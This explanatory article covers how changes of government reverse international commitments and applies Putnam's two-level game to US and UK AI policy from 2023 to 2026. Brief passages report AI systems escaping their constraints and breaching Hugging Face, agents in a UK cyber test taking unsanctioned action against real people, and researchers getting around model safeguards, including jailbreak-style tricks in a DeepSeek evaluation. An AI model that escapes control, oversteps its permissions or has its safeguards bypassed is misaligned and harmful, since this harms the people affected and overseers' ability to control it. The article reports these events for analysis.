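# Reversal of AI commitments after changes of government, and involuntary defection from agreements

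## Why governments fail to keep promises they made abroad

Governments promise one another to cut emissions, limit weapons, or test AI models and share what they learn. Some of these promises fail even though the people who made them meant to keep them. In September 2016, Barack Obama's administration joined the Paris Agreement, the 2015 accord on climate change. Nine months later, his successor, Donald Trump, announced that the United States would leave. Obama could not prevent this, and Trump had not made the promise himself.

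A *commitment* is a promise by a government about its future conduct, in any form from a speech to a treaty. A *partner* is another government that relies on it. Partners have reason to worry about cheating, but they also have to judge whether the negotiator can deliver what was promised, and for how long. That depends mostly on politics inside the promising country.

### The Bonn summit of 1978

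In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described diplomacy as a *two-level game*. A leader bargains with foreign counterparts at one table. Legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers sit at a second table at home, and they have to approve the same deal. Putnam's main case was the summit of seven Western leaders in Bonn in July 1978. One leader made a promise there that the other partners openly doubted, and later largely kept it.

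The Western economies were still recovering from the first oil shock. Washington wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate demand, while they complained about America's oil imports and the falling dollar. At the Bonn summit, the governments agreed on a package that addressed both complaints. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, agreed to a fiscal stimulus of up to 1% of national product, about DM13 billion according to the British prime minister's account in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation archive. According to the State Department's *Minutes of the Bonn Economic Summit Meeting*, Schmidt offered a range of ½ to 1% and President Jimmy Carter took the top of it. Takeo Fukuda of Japan pledged new efforts to reach 7% growth. Carter pledged to raise American oil prices, which federal controls held down, to the world level by the end of 1980, according to the declaration on the G7 Research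 Group's website.

Carter's energy programme was stalled in Congress, and West German leaders were often disappointed at his failure to pass it, according to a newspaper report from that month in the Papers Past archive. At Bonn he told reporters that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on four-fifths of the package (American Presidency Project). The oil tax, which was meant to raise the price of oil, was still unresolved.

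Carter's advisers had planned for the possibility that Congress would not act. In *Memorandum to President Carter*, Vance, Blumenthal and colleagues wrote that the other leaders did not care whether Congress or the president acted, so long as imports fell. A briefing paper in the State Department's historical series recommended that Carter raise prices by administrative action if Congress had not passed the oil tax by 31 December 1978. Carter also sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn before the summit. In a long private talk, Byrd persuaded Schmidt that it was politically impossible to lift the controls at once but possible to lift them by 1981.

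Germany and Japan then enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on his. Nothing in the agreement made their steps conditional on his, so he could have taken the benefits and done nothing. Congress kept blocking higher prices, and Carter's aides fought over the question all winter. In April 1979 he chose gradual decontrol by administrative action. Prices would reach world levels by October 1981, about nine months later than he had promised and safely after the 1980 election. Putnam still counts the pledge as fulfilled, and reports that both supporters and opponents of decontrol thought the Bonn commitment was instrumental in the decision.

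Carter had a legal way to act without Congress, which helped. Putnam gives more weight to the fact that a faction in each capital already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding but was losing the argument at home. Schmidt privately favoured a stimulus and, according to his advisers, let himself be pushed into it. Putnam concedes that it is hard to establish that the policies would not have been adopted without the summit.

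### Win-sets and the two kinds of defection

Putnam uses *ratification* for any domestic decision that a deal needs before it can take effect, such as a Senate vote. The decision need not be a vote. If trade unions in a debtor country withhold cooperation from an austerity programme that their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund, ratification has failed. *Formal ratification* means the legal act alone. A government's *win-set* is the set of all deals that would win approval at home in a yes-or-no choice against having no deal. Two governments can agree only on a deal that is in both their win-sets.

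A government can break a promise in two ways. In *voluntary defection*, it breaks a promise it could have kept, because it gains by doing so, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In *involuntary defection*, the negotiator cannot keep the promise because ratification at home failed. Putnam's classic example is from the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, when American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to approve the change.

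*Uncertainty and Ratification Failure* (Kibris, 2010) opens with the Turkish parliament's vote on 1 March 2003 to reject an agreement that would have let 62,000 American troops cross Turkey to open a northern front against Iraq. Ships carrying 35,000 soldiers were already waiting off the coast. In February, parliament had voted to let American advance teams in to modernise ports and airfields, and the head of the Turkish negotiating team later wrote that this first vote had misled both sides.

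Putnam argues that involuntary defection becomes more likely as the win-set, the range of agreements that could gain domestic approval, gets smaller. Anything that makes approval harder shrinks the win-set. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so 34 senators out of 100 can block one, and Putnam infers that partners will be warier of dealing with Americans. He notes that in 1985–87 the German government feared the Reagan administration could not carry out any promise to cut the budget deficit, however sincere the president was.

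But a small win-set can also help a negotiator. One who can credibly say that the legislature would reject a proposal gets better terms, if the two sides reach a deal at all. During the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that he needed the votes of 67 senators. Negotiators therefore have a motive to exaggerate their troubles at home, and a government that simply wants to abandon a promise has a motive to blame its parliament. Putnam admits that outsiders may struggle to tell voluntary from involuntary defection.

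### Why negotiators misjudge their own legislatures

Putnam mentions in a footnote that this account has a gap. If negotiators knew exactly what their legislatures would accept, they would never sign a deal that was going to fail, so a small win-set would lead to fewer or different agreements but not to broken promises.

Keisuke Iida built formal models of how domestic constraints affect ratification. In *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (1993), he found that these constraints endanger ratification only when information about domestic politics is incomplete. His 1996 model dealt directly with involuntary defection. As Humphreys describes it in *Strategic Ratification*, two negotiators split a dollar, and each country's ratifier insists on a minimum share for that country. Ratification fails because the negotiators do not know what the ratifiers will accept.

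An illustration with invented numbers makes the mechanism easier to see. Suppose countries A and B divide gains worth 100, and both get nothing if the deal fails. The negotiators know only that the smallest share A's legislature will accept is equally likely to lie anywhere from 30 to 50. A deal that gives A 45 passes if the true minimum is 45 or less, and the probability of that is

(45 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.75.

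So one in four such deals fails, even though neither side acts in bad faith. B's nominal share of 55 is worth only 0.75 × 55 = 41.25 on average. B would do better to offer 50 and be certain of approval, but it can only do that if its own legislature will accept 50. If B's legislature insists on 55, A can get at most 45, and the risk of failure remains.

Suppose A adopts a stricter voting rule, which moves the range of possible minimums up to 40–60. The same deal now passes with probability (45 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.25. This illustrates Putnam's claim about smaller win-sets, but it depends on the negotiator not knowing the minimum. A negotiator who knew that the minimum was 47 would not have signed for 45.

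Kibris argues that it may not help a leader to ask the legislature beforehand what it would accept. In this model, policies are points on a line. The foreign executive wants −1, the home executive wants 0, and the status quo is 1. The legislature's ideal lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and only the legislature knows where. It can announce an ideal before the talks, and afterwards it accepts any deal at least as close to its true ideal as the status quo is. If the negotiators believed the announcement, the legislature could get a better deal by sounding tougher than it is. The negotiators know this, so in equilibrium they learn nothing from the announcement. With a risk-neutral executive, the deal lands at 0 and passes only when the legislature's ideal is ½ or below, which has a probability of ½. A more cautious executive signs a deal closer to the status quo. If her loss grows with the square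 of the distance from her ideal, the formula gives a deal at 0.2, which passes with probability 0.6.

The model is very simplified (one legislature, one dimension, a single round of talks), but it is consistent with what case researchers have reported. Peter Evans, whom Kibris quotes, found no evidence that leaders judged their own domestic politics much more accurately than they judged their counterparts'.

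Humphreys objects that these models mostly treat the legislature as facing a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In trade or peace talks, a rejection often reopens bargaining, so legislators may vote down a deal they find acceptable in the hope of a better one. After the 2003 vote, the Turkish government talked of resubmitting the agreement. Some failed ratifications are therefore moves in a longer negotiation, and a leader who knew exactly what legislators would find acceptable might still face them.

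### When a successor breaks the promise

The legislature can also change, which adds to the uncertainty. Kibris credits Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff with a model in which an election falls between the negotiation and the ratification vote, so what the leader learned about the old parliament no longer applies. The election can also come after the deal has taken effect, as in the Paris case.

*Successor reversal* means that a new government deliberately cancels a commitment its predecessor was keeping. It fits neither of Putnam's categories well. The reversal looks voluntary if we treat the country as a single actor, since the new leader could have kept the promise. It is involuntary for the leader who made the promise, but not in Putnam's sense, which refers to failed ratification. The deal won whatever approval it needed at the time and may have held for years.

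One solution is to let win-sets change over time. Roesch's *The Six-Party Talks* treats every government as the agent of domestic "principals", and attributes the breakdown of agreements to changes in who those principals are or what they will accept. It applies this idea to American and North Korean policy on the North's nuclear weapons programme from 1994 to 2008, and finds that such changes were crucial to the fate of several agreements. Because the study covers only two countries and one dispute, it shows little more than that the idea is workable.

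Putnam's article offers a partial explanation. Each leader depends on a *supporting coalition* of domestic groups to hold office, and will avoid deals that hurt it. A trade agreement that helps Silicon Valley and harms steel towns was easy for Ronald Reagan to accept, but would have hurt Walter Mondale, his Democratic opponent in 1984, politically. Putnam used this to explain which deals leaders sign, but it applies equally to which inherited deals they keep. If a successor has a different coalition, the same agreement with the same partner may now hurt his own supporters. Statistical evidence is needed to test whether changes of coalition predict reversals.

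The prospect of future dealings also does less to prevent cheating when governments change. Putnam follows Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane in arguing that governments resist the temptation to renege when they expect to deal with each other again. But a departing leader will not take part in future negotiations, and the successor may win votes by scrapping a rival's policy. The successor does inherit any damage to the country's reputation, but the extent of that damage depends on whether partners blame the country or the individual leader, which Putnam left open.

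In an *implementation failure*, the commitment stays on paper while the law, money or staff it needs is delayed, cut or dropped. This is voluntary defection if the leader's own ministers leave the programme underfunded, but involuntary defection, under Putnam's broad definition of ratification, if a legislature withholds the money against the leader's wishes. A new government can also carry out a successor reversal this way without announcing it.

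### The legal forms of a promise

How easily any of this happens depends partly on the form of the promise. The table uses American terms where countries differ.

| Form | Who makes it | Who can undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech | A leader or minister | The speaker or any successor, without any legal step |
| Executive order | The president alone | The next president, by signing another order; Congress, by statute |
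| Agency programme | A minister or agency head | The next minister or agency head; the legislature, by cutting the money |
| Political commitment (an international promise that is not legally binding) | Leaders or ministers, often in a joint declaration | Any later government of a participating country, at any time |
| Executive agreement (binding in international law) | The president, without a two-thirds Senate vote | A later president, on the agreement's exit terms |
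| Treaty | The president, with two-thirds of the Senate | In practice a later president, usually after a notice period |
| Statute | The legislature, usually with the president's signature | The legislature, by repeal or amendment; an executive can still delay carrying it out |

A *notice period* is the time a treaty requires between announcing withdrawal and leaving. The table is qualified with "in practice" because it remains unsettled in American law whether a president needs the Senate's consent to leave a treaty. In December 1978, five months after Bonn, Carter gave notice that he was ending the US defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate. Members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who holds the power to end a treaty.

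Leaders often choose weaker forms of agreement on purpose. Verdier, in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, points out that informal arrangements spare governments the work of negotiating and ratifying a treaty, and argues that they last only where a disappointed government can turn to another partner. A leader who expects to lose a Senate vote can avoid it by signing a political commitment instead, but the next government can then withdraw without a vote too.

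A commitment that binds a country under international law can be easier to undo at home than one that does not. A president can withdraw the United States from an executive agreement that binds it under international law. Repealing an ordinary statute, which creates no obligation to a foreign partner, takes a majority in both houses of Congress and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

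## The revocation of the 2023 US executive order on AI

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It was domestic policy addressed to American agencies and companies, not an international agreement, so other governments had no say in ending it. But the United States used it to act on what it was promising those governments about testing AI models. One of the order's stated principles was to promote AI safety measures "with other nations, including our competitors".

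Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration then changed direction twice more without an intervening election. Sixteen months after the revocation, it set up a new scheme for examining AI models, and ten days later it barred foreign nationals from using two of them.

### What the order required

The strongest part of the order was a reporting duty for companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), the official text, required the Commerce Department to impose this duty under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order defined such a model as a broadly trained one with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do well at seriously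 dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control by deception.

Such companies had to describe their training runs, say who held the model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs), and explain how they protected both. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour.

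It is hard to know whether a model fits that definition before anyone has built it. Until Commerce wrote better criteria, the order used computing power as the test. The duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters had to report their location and capacity as well, starting at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed a cluster would need

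10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about eleven and a half days, to bring a model up to the general reporting threshold. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so in practice it would take longer.

These provisions required companies to disclose information but did not empower the government to stop a training run or block a release. A separate provision directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

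Most of the order's other provisions assigned work to agencies, much of it due within 90 to 270 days. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had to write guidelines for red-team testing. The Energy Department had to develop tools for checking whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The White House budget office had to issue guidance on the government's own use of AI, which it did in two 2024 memoranda, M-24-10 on how agencies use AI and M-24-18 on how they buy it.

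### How the Trump administration undid it

On 20 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked many of Biden's orders, including 14110. This did not by itself cancel what agencies had already issued under 14110. Two days later, the law firm Wiley Rein told clients in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) that the fate of many of these efforts was uncertain, and gave the budget office's memoranda as an example.

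On 23 January, the Trump administration issued Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directed three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old order. They had to identify anything that might get in the way of the new policy of sustaining and enhancing American "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption until they had done so. The budget office was given 60 days to revise its two memoranda "as necessary", rather than being told to repeal them.

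In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which controlled exports of advanced AI chips. The revocation of Order 14110 did not affect this rule, because it rested on export control law. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), published in the online law journal Just Security, recounts that the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule on the grounds that it "would have stifled American innovation". The rule mattered more directly to foreign governments than anything in Order 14110, because it governed what their companies could buy. Some of them may well have welcomed its end, since partners do not always lose when a policy is cancelled.

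### How much was left to repeal

The revocation arguably changed little. According to Wiley Rein, the Biden administration reported at the end of 2024 that agencies had met their goals under the order, apart from a few deadlines that fell in 2025, and a successor cannot undo a study that an agency has already published.

Some of the cooperation also never depended on the order's compulsory powers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NIST had agreements with the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, a period that includes the change of president. The government's AI safety institute also continued under other names. Two other Biden orders, on AI infrastructure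 and on cybersecurity, were still in force two days after the revocation, but that is too soon to tell much about whether they lasted.

The claim that agencies had met their goals came from a departing administration judging its own work. It also covers only tasks that can be finished, whereas companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" and Commerce had to keep the thresholds up to date. These continuing duties matter most for future models, and the models that alarmed officials in 2026 all came after the revocation. Order 14179 also affected completed work, since an agency can withdraw a guideline it has already issued.

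The argument therefore holds for many of the tasks the order gave agencies, but not for the reporting duty. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a president could require the reports again without a new law.

The revocation harmed partner countries indirectly. Revoking a domestic order leaves a country's international agreements in place but removes the means of carrying out any promises it made about overseeing its own companies. If those promises still formally stand, the result is an implementation failure, in this case one deliberately caused by a successor administration.

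### The order of June 2026

The administration maintained its AI policy through 2025. In December, Trump signed another order, on a national framework for AI policy, which cited Order 14179 (Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). On 2 June 2026, after a postponement the month before, he signed Order 14409, which asks AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The final text allows officials up to 30 days with each model (Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)), down from 90 in an earlier outline (Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026)).

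Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The Congressional Research Service agrees that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Order 14110. However, the central provisions on advanced models are quite different.

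| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obligation on companies | Mandatory reports | Voluntary participation |
| Which models | At first, those above a threshold of training computation | Those above a threshold of cyber capability, set through a classified benchmark |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Director of the National Security Agency |
| What the government gets | Information about training, security and test results | Access to the model itself for up to 30 days |
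| Main dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |

A company that takes part gives the government more than Order 14110's reporting rules required, since officials can test the model themselves, but a company can also stay out and give nothing. The new order's provisions on frontier models cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. It also sees a wider shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, towards security against outside threats.

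### The restrictions on Anthropic's models

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the government ordered the company, with immediate effect, to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

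The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic plays down the finding in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), saying that much weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic was an interested party, and the government had not published its order or its reasons when Just Security examined the case.

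Just Security thought the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which Commerce can tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Commerce has often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but never one this broad. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also describes this use of export law as unprecedented, because it targeted the mere use of a model. Ten days earlier Trump had signed an order whose section on frontier models disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing. The disclaimer applied only to that section, so there was no formal contradiction, but a company reading the order on 2 June would hardly have expected to need a licence.

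The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the terms in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not meet the terms.

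This brought back a form of reporting to the government, but through a private agreement with one company. Anthropic itself called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier model developers.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Over the summer, several of OpenAI's autonomous systems escaped their constraints, beginning in July with a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026), and the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety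 Promises*, 2026).

In early November the administration still had not said how it would monitor the companies (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). On 3 December officials met the signatories and announced some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announces a process for putting internal controls in place.
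- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the same day.

The companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). The dates make it easier to see whether a company has done what it said. But the companies choose their own auditors and write their own standards, and a later president could drop the arrangement as easily as Trump dropped Order 14110.

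On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named after his preferred term for AI and led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the role the government should play. It will also review how the government learns of breaches and hacks, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Clayton said Trump insisted on American primacy in AI, so the task force has to promote the industry as well as assess its risks.

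### The November 2026 midterms

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, so most effects of the election are still only expected. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts that hearings and demands for documents will come first. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, and from January they will be able to back such requests with subpoenas.

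Passing new law will be harder. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, and wrote the morning after the vote that Democrats might reach 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With those numbers, the Democrats would be four senators short of getting past a filibuster alone, and eleven senators and 29 representatives short of overriding a veto by Trump. In Putnam's terms, a binding federal law has to be in the win-set of a president who has resisted tighter regulation, or attract many Republican votes.

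It is also unclear how much of a mandate the result carries. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* (2026)), but Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races. There is no good evidence that the election influenced the White House either. The accord came a month before the vote, although its first deadlines fell a month after it.

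### Reversal without a change of government

Observers differ in how much they think the administration's AI policy changed. The Congressional Research Service reads Order 14409 as broadly a continuation of voluntary cooperation with industry, while Just Security calls the Anthropic order "a remarkable contrast" with the earlier hands-off approach. These judgements are compatible, because the written policy stayed voluntary throughout, but in practice the government was willing to take a product off the market.

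More capable models and alarming incidents are a likelier explanation for the timing than a change of supporting coalition, because the president was the same in January 2025 and June 2026 and his party held Congress on both dates. The coalition may help explain why the scheme is voluntary, since a voluntary scheme burdens the AI industry less than a mandatory one would and requires opponents of regulation to concede less.

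Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic when it imposed the June restrictions. In February, the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which counts only partly against that suspicion because Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

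Foreign users lost access even though they had no part in any of these disputes. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch" and said the EU needed to secure its own AI. A partner can see an election coming and prepare for a successor to change course, but in June 2026 partners had no election to watch for and no notice period. When access returned in July, the US government kept the power to cut it off again.

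## The renaming of the US and UK AI safety institutes

In 2023, Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Neither name now contains the word "safety". Britain's Labour government renamed its institute in February 2025, seven months after taking office. The Trump administration renamed the American one in June 2025 and again in autumn 2026.

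Neither institute can compel a company to do anything. Companies choose whether to give the institutes access to their models, and ministers decide how much money, staff and attention the institutes get. A government can therefore scale back its institute without repealing a law. Other governments that share test results with that institute may have to infer the change from small signs, such as a new name.

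### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the British institute. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that it would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He meant risks such as the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud.

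Kyle also said in the statement that the institute's work did not focus on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination, and that his department dealt with those subjects elsewhere. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country. He had also given it a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office.

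Kyle's "always" was an overstatement. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Sunak had also asked the institute to look at social harms, such as manipulation of public opinion and biased decisions in transport or emergency services. The institute had invited grant applications on these subjects. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, maintained that the focus had been on security from the start, which may well be true of most of its work. But Labour did drop a task its predecessor had assigned, so this was a small successor reversal. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for those harms. Foreign partners had less at stake, since they mainly wanted the institute's tests of dangerous capabilities.

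Meyer also thought the institute no longer seemed to be working on the danger of AI escaping human control. Kyle contradicted this in his letter eleven days later, warning that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute's later work supports the letter. In 2026 AISI, as the institute still calls itself, disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

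The British election may not have caused the UK institute's renaming. Labour had been in office for more than six months when Trump returned to the White House, and it renamed the institute within four weeks of his inauguration. In the same week, the British and American governments both declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Meyer reads the new name as part of a British strategy of aligning with Washington, which would make the American election the relevant one. Kyle attributed the change to national security and public expectations. The timing fits Meyer's reading but does not prove it.

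### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 under Executive Order 14110, inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency (Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). Elizabeth Kelly was its first director, and its initial budget, in 2024, was $10 million (EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*). It worked with the British institute to test models before their release and published the results (NIST's news list).

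The institute survived the revocation of the order, but the new administration left it out of the Paris summit. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the planned name and a draft press release that kept most of the institute's responsibilities. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials had apparently dropped the word "safety" late, after settling most of what the centre would do.

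In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick took a combative tone, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The statement then listed more familiar tasks for CAISI, which would make voluntary agreements with AI developers, help industry write voluntary standards, and test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. CAISI would also compare American AI with that of adversaries and look for backdoors in foreign systems.

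Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Investing News Network saw a "sharp departure" from Biden's policy. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's main role as "more or less the same", and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the continued focus on security and model evaluation. FedScoop's description fits the centre's testing work well, but fits its relations with other governments less well. The institute had previously brought its foreign counterparts together, whereas the last item in CAISI's mandate was to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

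CAISI's published evaluations also had a new emphasis on Chinese models. The earlier joint tests were of models that companies had handed over before release, but in his AI Action Plan of July 2025 Trump told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. The first major one compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model went along with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick took the results as proof that "American AI dominates".

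That is a safety finding in the ordinary sense, even though the government presented it as a result in a competition. An evaluation of another Chinese model followed in November (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). By March 2026, the centre's slides listed five areas of focus, starting with the spread of AI through the American economy and the adoption of American AI abroad, with secure deployment fourth (NIST 2026).

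### Directors, agreements and reports in 2026

The larger disruption came in 2026, without a change of name. In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House forced him out after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His replacement, Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

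The centre signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which built on earlier agreements that it had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives (CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). In May, the White House told it to take down the announcement while officials finished the executive order on testing that Trump signed in June. Taking down the announcement would not in itself end the agreements, and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes planned joint work with both the American and the British institute.

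A week after the June order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models internally. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials saw the instruction as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control over testing. Others were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

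In November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun asking why. Yet the centre had published two assessments of Chinese models in July, after the reported halt: NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July, and a joint study with the British institute six days later. The June instruction may have lapsed before a new one was issued, or it may never have covered Chinese models.

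The public learns little about how American models perform in government tests. The White House finished its framework for voluntary testing by early August and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part.

### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" (Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026)). The order directs the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the exact date of its renaming is uncertain. NIST's general AI page, now titled *Super intelligence*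 (2017), shows an edit date of 30 September, and the press was using the centre's new name by 12 October.

This second renaming was not specific to the centre. The Pentagon's AI office also became the Super Intelligence Office in November and kept all its programmes (The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026)). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, so a foreign reader could easily misunderstand the new title. The order defines the term as the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, but it also calls for officials to work on a possible new definition within 60 days (TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*).

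The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The other differences are minor, such as a reference to "NIST staff" where the earlier text named one of NIST's laboratories.

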